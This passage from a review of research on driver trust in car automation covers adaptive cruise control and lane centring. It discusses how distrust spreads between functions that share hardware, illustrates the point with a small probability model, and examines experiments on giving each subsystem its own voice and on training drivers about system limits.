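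Drivers also seem to know more about limitations they can anticipate. In 2020, Singer and Jenness trained drivers to use a car with ACC and lane-keeping assistance. Afterwards, most knew about some of its limitations, such as heavy rain, snow and badly faded lane markings. But a majority still thought the car would probably or definitely avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard or if they were approaching a slow motorcycle. Drivers can see when lane markings are faded, but they can't tell by looking at a motorcycle that the sensors may miss it. However, drivers may instead know about lane markings because manuals and trainers mention them more often.

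Victor and colleagues published a test-track experiment in 2018, which DeGuzman and Donmez also describe. Participants drove a car with ACC and lane-keeping assistance towards a stationary inflatable vehicle that ACC could not handle. Although they had been trained on the automation's limitations and saw the obstacle before reaching it, 28% did not take over in time to avoid hitting it. Many of them said in interviews afterwards that they had trusted or expected the car to deal with the situation.

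These drivers had been trained and were watching the road, so a lack of information or attention can't fully explain what they did. The experiment doesn't show why they were confident. Their confidence may have come from the smooth steering, ACC's handling of moving traffic, or a belief that the researchers wouldn't let them crash.

The San Antonio collision raises the same problem. The Ford was holding its lane when it hit a stationary Honda that its ACC was not designed to slow down for at that speed. The automation may have seemed to the driver to be working well until impact, because the steering, the easiest part to observe, showed no sign of trouble.

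The investigation doesn't establish that the driver reasoned from one function to the other. The NTSB's findings of distraction and overreliance concern the driver's attention and behaviour, not beliefs about each function. The driver may have believed that the car would brake because ACC had always slowed down behind *moving* cars, a belief that didn't depend on the steering. Or the driver may have glanced at the navigation screen without any particular belief about stationary vehicles. We also can't tell whether an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the Honda after the Chevrolet ahead swerved out of the way.

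There is also some evidence that using a function more reduces misplaced trust in it. DeGuzman and Donmez found that owners who used ACC on most or nearly all of their drives trusted it less than those who used it rarely or sometimes, by about 0.4 points out of 5. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and only 27 of the 94 ACC owners were frequent users. If the difference is real, frequent users may have become more cautious after seeing ACC behave oddly. For lane-keeping assistance the difference was smaller and clearly not significant, perhaps because drivers already knew more about its limitations.

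A simple experiment could test whether drivers infer how well a car brakes from how well it steers. Two groups would drive the same simulated car with the same ACC, but the steering would be smooth for one group and slightly jerky for the other. Neither group would meet a stationary vehicle. Afterwards, researchers would ask the drivers how likely the car was to brake for one. Both groups would have the same evidence about ACC, so if the group with smooth steering thought braking was more likely, the steering must have caused the difference.

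## When one function fails, should trust in the others fall, and does it?

Whether a driver should trust lane centring less after ACC fails depends on the cause. The driver has reason to if the fault is in a camera that both functions use, but not if it is in a part that only ACC uses. Drivers can rarely tell which has happened while driving. Researchers also know little about how much one function's failure lowers drivers' trust in the others, because most driving experiments make the whole automation fail and then ask for a single rating of it.

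### Parts that several functions share

Carmakers' repair instructions are a good guide to which functions depend on the same parts. GM's *All Active Safety Features Inoperable* (2025), a bulletin for technicians, covers 15 models on which ten features can fail at the same time, including ACC, lane keep assist, blind zone alert and Super Cruise, the company's hands-free driving system. The cause is a software fault in one computer, the image processing module. GM tells technicians not to use the bulletin if only one feature has failed, presumably because that points to a different cause.

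Driver assistance functions have shared parts in this way for years. On some Audis from as early as 2011, a bad video signal to the image processing unit can disable ACC, the lane assistant and the speed limit display. According to Audi's *Various driver assist systems unavailable* (2024), the driver may see a message about one of these or about several, so a fault in a shared part can look like the failure of a single function. GM's *Engineering Information* (2020) describes 2020 Buick Encore GX cars whose ACC, lane keep assist and collision alert did not work until a technician reprogrammed, aligned or replaced the shared front camera module.

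Some shared faults appear only in certain conditions. Ford recalled about 255,000 SUVs in 2026 because their image processing module could overload and reset when tracking many moving vehicles and pedestrians. TFLcar's *Nearly 255,000 Ford and Lincoln SUVs Recalled for Rearview Camera and ADAS Problems* (2026) lists the warnings drivers might see, including "Front Camera Fault" and "Lane-Keeping System Off". WardsAuto reports that the module also supports blind-spot monitoring and works with five radar sensors. If one function fails in such a car on a crowded street, the driver has good reason to watch the others whenever the streets are crowded, but less reason on an empty motorway.

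Lane change assistance probably shares the forward camera and the computer with lane centring and ACC, but it also uses sensors that face the side and rear. A blocked rear sensor could stop lane changes without affecting how the car holds its lane. Lane change assistance and lane centring both steer the car, whereas ACC controls the engine and brakes. An error during a lane change may therefore be better evidence about lane centring than about ACC.

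In most of these cases, the functions switch off and a warning appears. A shared fault is harder to notice when the functions stay on but work badly. In 2023, a manufacturer recalled some vehicles because it had calibrated their camera and anti-lock brake module for the wrong wheelbase. In a curve, their emergency braking could start late and then be harder to compensate. A driver who felt this could not have known that the cause was a setting that other functions also used.

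### A model with one shared part

A small invented model shows how much one function's error should affect a driver's expectations of another. Functions A and B both depend on a shared camera, and each also depends on a part that only it uses.

Each of these three parts is faulty with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and its condition does not change between drives. A function errs on a drive with probability 0.05 if both of its parts are sound and 0.5 if either is faulty.

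Before the first drive, the probability that both of A's parts are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves 0.19 for at least one fault. A's predicted error is therefore:

0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.0405 + 0.095 = 0.1355, or 13.6%

B has the same predicted error. Now suppose that A errs once. Of the 0.1355, 0.095 comes from cases in which A has a faulty part, so the probability of a fault rises from 19% to 0.095 ÷ 0.1355, or 70.1%. A's predicted error on the next drive becomes:

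0.701 × 0.5 + 0.299 × 0.05 = 0.365, or 36.5%

A's error matters for B only because the camera may have caused it. The probability that the camera is faulty and A errs is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.1355, the overall probability that A errs, gives 0.369, so the probability of a faulty camera rises from 10% to 36.9%.

If the camera is faulty, B errs with probability 0.5. If it is sound, B's own part may still be faulty, and B errs with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. Combining the two cases gives B's new predicted error:

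0.369 × 0.5 + 0.631 × 0.095 = 0.244, or 24.4%

B's predicted error has risen by about 11 percentage points and A's by about 23. Spillover, the change in B divided by the change in A, is 0.47 when calculated from the unrounded changes. If each function had its own camera instead, A's predicted error would rise by the same amount, but B's would stay at 13.6%.

The spillover depends heavily on how likely the shared part is to have caused the failure. The table shows the same calculation with other fault rates.

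| Probability that the shared part is faulty | Probability that each function's own part is faulty | Rational spillover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shared part | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

When ACC and steering share a camera, how much an ACC error should lower trust in the steering depends partly on how often the camera goes wrong. If it almost never does, the error probably came from somewhere else, and the driver should trust the steering nearly as much as before.

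The driver can also learn from how B behaves. Suppose B works properly on the drive when A errs. This makes a faulty camera less likely, so B's predicted error rises only to 17.9% and A's to 33.9%, a spillover of 0.21. If B works properly on the next drive too, with A switched off, B's predicted error falls to 12.8%, slightly below where it started. If the driver had not observed A at all, two good drives would have lowered it to 7.7%, so A's error still keeps the prediction higher than it would otherwise be. But a driver who has watched lane centring work for months has much better evidence about it than a single ACC error provides.

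The same reasoning makes the system-wide trust that participants showed in the gauge experiments seem less foolish, since they could reasonably suspect that identical gauges ran the same software.

Some errors are design limits rather than faults. When the Ford Mach-E's ACC does not slow down for a stationary vehicle at 70 mph, it is working as designed. A driver who knows this has no reason to trust lane centring less, because the limit is not evidence of a problem with the camera. But a driver who doesn't know can't tell whether the camera failed to detect the vehicle, and would be right to wonder what else it is missing. The appropriate spillover can therefore differ between two drivers who saw the same event.

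The model predicts errors, but a driver's trust may also depend on things like the maker's reputation. Its probabilities are made up, and drivers can't easily find out the real fault rates. It mainly helps to show that neither complete separation nor complete spillover is the right standard for every car.

### Driving systems trained end to end

In the model, each function has a part of its own. This fits a car reasonably well when one program manages the gap to the vehicle ahead and another manages the position in the lane, even if both use the same camera. It fits less well when developers train the driving system end to end. In the simplest version, a single neural network learns from examples of driving to turn sensor data directly into a path for the car, or into steering and speed commands. Other versions keep separate stages for perception and planning but train them together.

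The car may still have separate buttons for speed control and steering, but the same learned model would control much of what happens after the driver presses either one. In the table's terms, almost all the risk would be in the shared part, and the rational spillover would be close to 1.

Still, the network may follow other cars smoothly because its training data contained a lot of ordinary traffic, yet handle temporary lane markings poorly because the data contained few of them. If it brakes for no reason at roadworks, the driver should expect steering trouble at roadworks as well, but not necessarily harsh braking on a clear motorway. For such a car, it may be more useful to vary trust by situation than by function.

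Updates also become harder to judge, because developers who retrain the network to make braking gentler may also change how it steers. A single update could therefore make a driver's experience with both functions out of date. Researchers would lose a natural experiment, since they could no longer assume that an update to the speed control had left the steering unchanged.

### When the whole automation fails

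In two simulator experiments, researchers at Ulm University tracked how failures affected participants' trust in the automation. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, so participants could play a game on a tablet while it drove. In the first experiment, 31 people rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven automatic overtaking manoeuvres. For 16 of them, the automation malfunctioned about halfway through. It gave a warning, then slowed the car and stopped it at the side of the road.

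Average trust in this group fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. By the seventh manoeuvre, the last, trust did not differ significantly between people who had experienced the malfunction and those who hadn't. Trust also dipped briefly when the car asked the driver to take over in a situation it couldn't handle. After a second such request, near the end, trust was still falling at the final rating.

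The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether preparation would prevent the fall. Among the 11 people who experienced the malfunction unprepared, average trust dropped from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered to 5.55. Another 12 had learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could interfere with the sensors, and had practised with the malfunction. Their average trust went from 5.75 to 5.67. Only the unprepared group's drop was statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two drops differed, and the groups were very small. If preparation did help, either the explanation or the practice could have been responsible.

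Neither experiment measured trust in steering and speed control separately. The malfunction also stopped the whole car, so no working function was left for distrust to spread to.

If trust can return within a single overtaking manoeuvre, a questionnaire at the end of the drive may come too late to detect spillover. In the invented model, A would need four good drives to bring its predicted error back below 13.6%. That doesn't mean the Ulm participants regained trust too quickly, because the malfunction they saw ended safely and the model's fault rates are arbitrary.

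### Repeated drives in a city

A team at the Technical University of Munich looked at longer use in two simulator studies published in 2026. The 45 participants each made five 25-minute drives through a city, spread over 9 to 13 days. Their simulated Level 2 car let them take their hands off the wheel, but it tracked their eyes and warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time or for ten seconds in any thirty.

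For the 22 people in the first study, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. The 23 people in the second study met five limits of the automation on every drive, such as a give-way junction or heavy rain. Each time, four seconds before the automation switched off, a message told them to take over.

Trust in the flawless automation rose a little over the early drives and then levelled off. People who encountered the automation's limits trusted it less and looked more at the instrument display, which showed whether the automation was on. Both groups had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, and this share didn't change significantly over the five drives. The eye-tracking warnings may have kept it from rising.

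Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to react to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and a construction barrier in its lane. The display still showed the automation as active.

| What drivers did | Study without limits | Study with limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total number of drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the barrier, or hit it | 8 | 4 |
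| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered the system's limits also reacted significantly faster. But the researchers ran the two studies several months apart and did not randomly assign people to them, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

As in Ulm, participants rated the automation as a whole. The car could have avoided the barrier either by braking or by changing lanes, so the failure was not confined to one function. The studies therefore can't show whether drivers blamed the speed control, the steering or both.

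These findings suggest that caution can usefully spread from one kind of problem to another. People who had met the announced limits seemed readier for a construction barrier, although none of those limits involved one. After an ACC error, the best response may likewise be to watch the steering more closely for a while, even if it is probably fine. If the steering is working, watching it closely does little harm, whereas switching it off means losing whatever help it gives.

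Drivers on real roads may become less attentive as they use partial automation. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week field trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which controls both speed and steering. Attention got worse later in the trial in two of the three groups, and the third group was often distracted from the start. Drivers who look away more will miss some of the small errors that could have taught them which function to watch.

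### When only the steering fails

Shen (2016), in *Quantifying Drivers' Responses to Failures of Semi-autonomous Vehicle Systems*, came closer to testing spillover by making the steering fail while ACC kept working. The steering function, which Shen calls lane keeping, was a form of lane centring. In the first of these simulator experiments, 15 of the 18 people who used it with ACC did not hold the wheel during normal driving.

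That experiment had 36 participants aged 18 to 25, half of whom used the steering function without ACC. The steering failed three times in 15 minutes, with two beeps each time. When ACC was off, 17 of 18 drivers lifted their foot from the accelerator before taking hold of the wheel. When ACC was on, all 18 steered before touching a pedal, and the car kept going at 65 mph. The drivers using ACC also took longer to react and drifted further from the centre of the lane.

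The drivers with ACC took over the steering, which had failed, and left ACC running, at least at first. This fits component-specific reliance, but even a driver who had suddenly lost all trust in ACC would probably have grabbed the wheel first, because a car leaving its lane needs steering before anything else.

In the second experiment, 24 people drove with both functions on and another 24 drove manually. Twice, a gust of wind pushed the car towards the shoulder. In the automated cars, the steering function failed at the same moment without warning. The drivers of these cars took 1.27 seconds on average to start steering, compared with 0.69 seconds for the manual drivers, and spent more than twice as long outside the lane.

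Afterwards, the drivers who had used the automation rated the steering function on three statements, such as "I trust the lane keeping system". Their total score averaged 8.1 on a scale from 3 to 15, a little below the midpoint. They had not rated the function before the failures, so the size of any fall in trust is unknown. They did not rate ACC either, so neither part of the spillover ratio can be calculated.

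With a few extra questions, Shen could have tested whether drivers reason as the model describes. Half the drivers could have been told that the two functions shared a camera and the other half that they did not, and all of them asked how much they trusted each function before and after the failures. If drivers took this information into account, trust in ACC would have fallen more among those told that the camera was shared.

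In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had fifteen drivers use a simulated adaptive cruise control (ACC) over ten days. The ACC was 100%, 50% or 0% reliable, depending on the driver's group. Reliability affected how much drivers trusted it, and trust rose over time in the fully reliable group. This shows that drivers can learn from one function's record, although each group had only about five people. Drivers rated their trust in ACC, so the results don't show whether its errors would have reduced trust in automated steering.

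None of these driving experiments made one function fail and then measured the change in trust in another, and there may be no published experiment that did. Something similar happens in real cars, where steering support sometimes drops out while speed control continues. Novakazi, Orlovska and colleagues (2020), in *Stepping over the Threshold*, recorded the use of ACC and Pilot Assist in 132 Volvos for seven months and interviewed 12 of the drivers. When Pilot Assist went into standby, the car still accelerated, braked and kept its distance, but it stopped steering. All 12 drivers said that people often miss the small symbol showing this. One looked up from the navigation screen to find the car between two lanes.

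After such surprises, some drivers went on trusting ACC but stayed wary of Pilot Assist (PA), which resembles component-specific trust. One said of ACC, "It doesn't surprise me like PA does." Others stopped using the functions altogether, which resembles system-wide trust. However, the interviews took place after the drivers had formed their habits, and nobody had recorded their trust before the surprises. Volvo Cars employed all 12 drivers and two of the four researchers.

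The driving records contain the same mixture. Twenty-one drivers used ACC heavily and Pilot Assist at most a third as much, 24 preferred Pilot Assist, 77 had no clear preference, and the other ten hardly used either. Most drivers' level of use changed little over the seven months, so Novakazi and colleagues had few changes they could have traced to a particular failure. A driver who gave up both functions may have lost trust in both, or may have decided that checking whether the steering assistance was still on was more work than steering without it.

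## Does giving each subsystem its own voice help?

Giving each function its own name and voice might help drivers tell the functions apart. Drivers might then judge speed control and steering separately, and blame only the one that failed. Researchers have tried versions of this idea in a simulated smart home, a simulated car and a set of comic strips. In the smart home, separate voices kept trust in the working parts steady when another part failed, but students who heard only one voice ended up with trust that better matched the parts' reliability. In the car, separate voices made no significant difference. Neither experiment gave ACC and lane centring separate voices.

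### Why a voice might separate two functions

Lopez, Heather Watkins and Richard Pak, who ran the smart-home experiment, argue that people divide a machine into parts according to how it appears to them, regardless of how its software is structured. Drivers think of ACC as one function, for example, even though it runs many algorithms. If the interface determines how people divide the machine, designers can change those divisions without changing how any function works.

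Making the parts look different may not be enough to keep people's trust in them separate. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, people supervised four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and one unreliable drone still reduced their trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people noticed the differences but still thought of each aircraft as just another drone.

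Voices might work better because people tend to treat a voice as belonging to someone. Nass, Steuer and Tauber found in 1994 that people distinguished between several voices even when they all came from the same device. A driver who hears one voice announce that the steering needs help, and another confirm the distance to the car in front, might keep a separate opinion of each voice. Carmakers could also add voices cheaply, since many cars already have a voice assistant.

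### One assistant or four

The 82 students in the experiment used a mock-up of a phone app to set the lights in four rooms of an imaginary house. On each trial they got a target brightness for every room. They could move a slider themselves or hand the room over to a voice assistant, with no time limit and no penalty for mistakes.

Half the students had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other half had one assistant per room, each with its own name and its own female voice from Apple's text-to-speech software. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it failed 40% of the time in the living room but still worked perfectly in the bedroom, kitchen and dining room.

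After each trial, students heard whether the assistant had set the lights correctly in each room they had handed over. The message named the room, so students with one assistant could tell which room was failing as easily as students with four. This makes any difference between the groups easier to attribute to the separate voices than if those voices had also come with extra information.

The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100, once after the first 12 trials and once at the end.

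| Group | Room | Trust after 12 trials | Trust at the end | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One voice | Living room (failing) | 47.2 | 20.9 | −26.4 |
| One voice | Average of the other three | 45.8 | 65.2 | +19.4 |
| Four voices | Living room (failing) | 44.7 | 23.8 | −20.9 |
| Four voices | Average of the other three | 45.0 | 42.0 | −3.1 |

Trust changed significantly in all four rooms with one voice, but only in the living room with four. The two groups' patterns also differed significantly. However, students' ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 40 points for the reliable rooms in the four-voice group at the end. With 41 students in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a real fall in trust of several points.

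Lopez and colleagues classify the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room coincided with changes in trust in all of them. They classify the four-voice result as component-specific trust and describe it as the first evidence that humanlike design can make trust in a consumer system more component-specific.

With one voice, trust in the good rooms rose. This is a contrast pattern, unlike the system-wide trust in the gauge experiments, where one bad aid reduced trust in the good ones. Lopez and colleagues had not expected this, although they cite a 2008 study by Ross in which people also trusted a reliable aid more when it was next to an unreliable one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separate voices stop distrust from spreading, because distrust didn't spread even with one voice.

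### Which group had the better trust?

Spillover and the differentiation ratio lead to opposite conclusions about whether separate voices help. Neither measure appears in the paper, but both can be calculated from its table of average ratings.

Spillover from the living room to the reliable rooms is −0.74 (19.4 ÷ −26.4) with one voice and 0.15 (−3.1 ÷ −20.9) with four. The rooms' reliability differed by 40 points at the end, so the differentiation ratio is 1.11 (44.4 ÷ 40) with one voice and 0.46 (18.2 ÷ 40) with four.

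| Measure | One voice | Four voices | Ideal value here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spillover | −0.74 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Differentiation ratio | 1.11 | 0.46 | 1 |

The rooms were independent, so the living room's failures contained no information about the kitchen, and the ideal spillover was 0. The students with four voices came closer to that. But the difference in their trust was less than half of what the difference in reliability would justify, while the students with one voice were close to the right difference.

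Comparing trust ratings with reliability is a little safer here than usual, because the question explained "trust" as believing in the accuracy of the automation. If we take the ratings literally, both groups trusted everything too little. Students with one voice undertrusted the reliable rooms by 35 points and the living room by 39. Students with four voices undertrusted the living room by 36 points and the reliable rooms by 58. They gave the reliable rooms an average of 42 out of 100, although the automation there had never failed.

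So a separate voice for each room kept trust in the reliable rooms stable, but much too low. If the same happened in a car, an ACC fault would leave a driver's trust in lane centring unchanged, which is good only if that trust was about right beforehand.

### Contrast or practice

Trust in the reliable rooms might have risen in the one-voice group simply because those students were learning how good the automation was. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since average trust was below 50 after the first block even though every room had worked perfectly. They still prefer their own explanation, because they consider it a strong sign of system-wide trust when people change their opinion of one part while its reliability stays the same and another part gets worse.

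That argument is unconvincing because trust usually rises with experience even when reliability stays the same, as it did for the drivers who used ACC ten times over two months. The students also had little experience when they gave their first ratings. They had handed over each room on about 35% of the first 12 trials, or roughly four times, and some had probably never handed over a given room. Another 48 trials very likely affected their opinion of automation that always worked.

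There was no control group whose living room never failed, so we can't tell how much trust rises through practice alone. The spillover figures therefore depend on the size of the practice effect we assume. In the next table, we subtract an assumed practice effect from every change in trust before calculating spillover.

| Assumed rise from practice alone | Spillover with one voice | Spillover with four voices |
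| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | −0.74 | 0.15 |
| 10 points | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 20 points | 0.01 | 0.56 |

If practice alone would have raised trust by 20 points, the conclusion reverses. In that case, the living room's failures had no effect on how the students with one voice rated the reliable rooms, because their trust in those rooms rose by almost exactly that much. The students with four voices lost three points instead of gaining 20, so distrust did spread among them. The true practice effect is unknown and may have differed between the groups, but subtracting even 10 points for practice would leave the four-voice group's change in trust further from zero than the one-voice group's.

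Separate voices might also slow learning. Students with one assistant could treat every success in any room as evidence about that assistant, while students with four had to judge each one from about a quarter of the evidence. This would explain why trust in the reliable rooms didn't grow in the four-voice group, but the experiment can't confirm it.

### What the students did

The experiment also recorded how often students handed each room over to the automation. After the living room began to fail, students handed it over less and the other rooms more. Lopez and colleagues found no significant evidence that this pattern depended on the number of voices. The voices seemed to affect students' opinions of the automation more than their use of it.

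The averages are less clear-cut than that summary. With one voice, students used the reliable rooms in 34% of trials in the first block and 51% in the second. With four voices, use went from 36% to 35%, so the overall rise came entirely from the one-voice group. Use varied so much between students that the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect that 82 people were too few to establish.

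Lopez and colleagues argue that differences in exposure to the automation can't explain the differences in trust, because use was similar in the two groups. But judging from the averages, a typical student with one voice heard about 73 reports of success from the reliable rooms in the second block, while a typical student with four voices heard about 50. Hearing more successes could have raised trust, or higher trust could have led students to hand over more rooms and so hear more successes.

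Two other measures were uninformative. Students rarely corrected a room after handing it over, and their confidence in doing the task without help averaged more than 90 out of 100. They didn't need the assistants, and mistakes had no consequences for them.

Lopez and colleagues think that this freedom may have helped students judge the rooms separately. If so, separate voices may help only in relaxed settings. A driver on an empty motorway has some of this freedom, since they can switch off lane centring and steer at any time. But a driver who has just felt ACC brake hard in heavy traffic has only seconds to decide which functions to keep using.

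### A driving voice and an infotainment voice

In *Beyond the Halo*, Torggler, Edwards and Wintersberger (2022) tested the idea in a simulated car, with one voice for the driving automation and another for the infotainment system. Wintersberger published an extended version a year later and thanked Torggler in it for helping to conduct the experiment, so the two publications count as one test.

Participants supervised a Level 2 car while reading and talking to the conversational agents. The reading gave them a reason to look away from the road. Someone who trusted the driving automation too much could therefore show it by reading for too long, whereas a student who trusts a light switch too much can show it only in a rating. The researchers collected trust ratings and recorded how participants monitored the car and drove.

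Wintersberger expected the separate voices to help people calibrate their trust in each subsystem. None of the three kinds of measure confirmed this. Participants distinguished well between the subsystems anyway. They based their trust, both in general and in particular situations, mainly on how they perceived the driving automation.

The most likely reason for the result is that participants already judged the subsystems separately, so giving each its own voice had little to add. Almost everybody knows that the software that plays music isn't the software that steers. The experiment would have been a better test of separate voices if participants had started out confused about the difference, or if the subsystems had been more alike.

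ACC and lane centring are much more alike. Both are driving functions, drivers often use them at the same time, and the experiment used a single voice for all of the driving automation. It therefore doesn't show whether separate voices for ACC and lane centring would help a driver who trusts the infotainment system and the driving automation to different degrees but can't tell which part of the driving automation is less reliable. A shared driving voice might even make ACC and lane centring seem more like one agent, although nobody has tested that either.

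The finding also suggests that the halo effect from infotainment is weaker than a reader might have assumed from the 2019 simulator study by Frison, Wintersberger and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because trust that depends mainly on the driving can still change a little when the screen is ugly or frustrating.

It is also mildly reassuring for studies in which drivers give "the car" a single rating. The radio and the maps don't distort that rating much if drivers base it mostly on the driving.

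People in both the smart-home and simulated-car experiments distinguished between subsystems without needing separate voices. In the smart home, the students with one assistant finished with 44 points more trust in the reliable rooms than in the living room. Separate voices are meant to stop people from treating a system as a single unit, which most of these participants apparently did only slightly or not at all.

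### Characters with job titles

A voice is a fairly weak sign of a separate agent, so a natural next step was to give each agent a body and a role. Premstaller, Kotsios and Wintersberger (2023), in *Embodied Conversational Agent Teams for Trust Calibration in Automated Vehicles*, drew comic strips of people interacting with such agents in an automated car. The agents formed a company hierarchy in one version and a spaceship crew in another. Respondents to an online survey compared these teams with single agents.

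The team seemed to help with trust calibration in the company version but not in the spaceship version. Perhaps this is because most people have some experience of a workplace where different staff are responsible for different things, while a spaceship crew might seem to succeed or fail together. But Premstaller and colleagues also report that only some of the personalities came across as intended, so the company version may have done better because its characters had clearer personalities rather than because a company is a better model for a car.

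Reading a comic strip also leaves out the trust that comes from experience. Readers can say which character seems responsible for what, and that helps in deciding what to build, but they can't learn over several weeks that one character's function brakes well and another's drifts in bends. Their answers, like those about the oxygen mask story, show what people expect to feel.

According to *Beyond Voice Assistants* (2024), a study of a social robot for cars, the survey divided the car into three areas: automated driving, infotainment (such as music, calls and climate control) and maintenance (such as service reminders). The robot study cites the survey as showing that these areas need different agents with different levels of trust, but a survey with one positive and one negative result cannot support so strong a conclusion. Like the driving simulator experiment, the survey also did not separate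 speed control from steering.

Specialised agents may also lead drivers to trust a weak function too much. *Voice orientation of conversational interfaces in vehicles* reports an experiment that compared one generalist agent, covering both home and car, with a pair of specialists. People found the specialists easier to use and more credible. Greater credibility helps only if the function deserves it. If lane change assistance is the least capable function in the car, giving it its own expert-sounding voice could make drivers trust it more when they should trust it least, even as it helped them distinguish between the functions.

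### A single assistant for everything

Carmakers may instead be moving towards one assistant that talks about everything. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, notes that NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already sell cars with virtual characters. The characters mostly handle infotainment for now, but Hardin expects them to take on more driving-related tasks.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) warns that using one conversational interface for route advice, hazard explanations and help with control could make the boundaries between these capabilities less obvious. A driver who gets good restaurant tips and sensible detours from an assistant might become more willing to let the car handle a difficult manoeuvre. Feng presents this as something to investigate, not an established effect. The paper is mainly about Level 3 cars, but the same confusion could arise at Level 2.

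Feng suggests testing this by varying the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving separately, while keeping the presentation the same. In effect, this would test whether trust spills over between the car's talking and its driving. Feng considers ratings weaker evidence than whether people later hand over control, how closely they watch the car and how they respond to its limitations. The test should also include failures, because a fluent and sympathetic conversation after a driving error might make people willing to use the automation again before anyone has fixed the problem.

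Hardin's more basic objection to giving a driving function a voice is that the voice usually isn't part of the function. In most research designs, the talking agent is a separate program. At its simplest, it observes what the car does and comments on it, much like a passenger, but it sounds as though it knows the car's reasons. If lane centring makes the car swerve and a "steering" agent explains why, the explanation may be a guess. Drivers might then judge the steering by an agent that has no access to it. Hardin also cites a review that found humanlike agents can increase over-reliance on driving automation.

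Hardin concludes from the voice experiment in the simulated car that separating the agents probably won't work by itself, and that agents should describe their abilities and limits more honestly. The call for honesty is sensible whatever the evidence on voices. But the conclusion about separating agents relies heavily on one result from people who already told the two subsystems apart. Separate voices might still help people who can't.

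Separate voices could also lead drivers to treat the functions as more independent than they are. Unlike the rooms in the smart home, ACC and lane centring may share a camera. Two voices with different names would suggest that the functions are unrelated. If a camera fault then made ACC brake for no reason, a driver who believed this would be too confident in the steering. Lopez and colleagues make a related point about industrial plants, where a designer may want operators to stop using every subsystem when one becomes unreliable.

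A useful experiment in a car would give half the drivers one voice for both ACC and lane centring, and the other half a separate voice for each. Both groups would hear the same words, including the name of the function, so that only the voices differed. ACC would then malfunction for half of each group, and the other half would serve as controls.

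## Which information, training and displays help drivers tell functions apart?

A spoken message can help a driver tell functions apart only if it contains information specific to one function, whatever voice is used. Drivers can get such information from instruction before a drive, displays during it, and weeks of experience. There is good evidence that all three change trust or behaviour. There is much less evidence that they change trust in one function without changing trust in the others, because most experimenters have studied ACC on its own or asked for one rating of the whole car.

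### Learning the limits before driving

In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of ACC. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the results. The three groups of 17 drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with identical ACC, while doing a visual task. Beggiato used their pace on this task to measure their awareness of possible trouble, since drivers who expect trouble should do less of the task. The pace also gives some idea of how much they relied on ACC at that moment.

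| Description of ACC | Trust in ACC over the three drives | Side task in situations that ACC might not handle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers slowed down on it in advance |
| Incomplete (left out the problems) | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers slowed down on it only after a first surprise |
| Incorrect (added problems that never occurred) | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers were already less careful by the second drive |

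As a designer would hope, the correctly informed drivers trusted ACC more but put the side task aside in situations where ACC might need help. A questionnaire alone would have recorded only the increase in trust, which a reader might have mistaken for growing complacency.

Drivers with the incomplete description also learned where to be careful, but their trust in ACC as a whole kept falling. Beggiato concludes that failures do not lower trust if drivers know about them beforehand. This loosely fits *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), which reported a smaller dip in trust among the prepared drivers at Ulm.

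The description therefore changed how much drivers trusted ACC and, only in certain situations, how much they relied on it. The experiment tested only ACC, so it can't show whether a warning about ACC would also have made drivers wary of automated steering.

Instruction also has to reach drivers, but Kim cites research showing that most people who collect a new car get little or no information about its automation, and that very few read the manual. Even good training may not be enough to prevent a collision, as some of the trained drivers in the test-track experiment still hit the inflatable car.

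### More trust in a worse car

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, tested "informed safety", or telling people about the safety limits of their automated car. The simulated car had Level 4 automation, which needs no human supervision within its design conditions. Participants sat in the passenger seat with an emergency stop button. They earned a point for every second of automated driving, gained 200 for a necessary stop, and lost 200 for an unnecessary one and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the ride.

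Each ride lasted about ten minutes and contained five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction or a traffic light in fog. The low-capability car could handle one of the five hazards and the high-capability car could handle four. Twenty-one people rode twice in the low-capability car and 12 rode twice in the high-capability one. Before the second ride, they heard a script about the car's limits. According to one script, the supplier had saved money by fitting a single cheap camera, and such cameras work poorly in rain, fog and bright light.

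| Average per ride | Low capability, before script | Low capability, after script | High capability, before script | High capability, after script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the system (out of 100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Unnecessary stops | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Accidents | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

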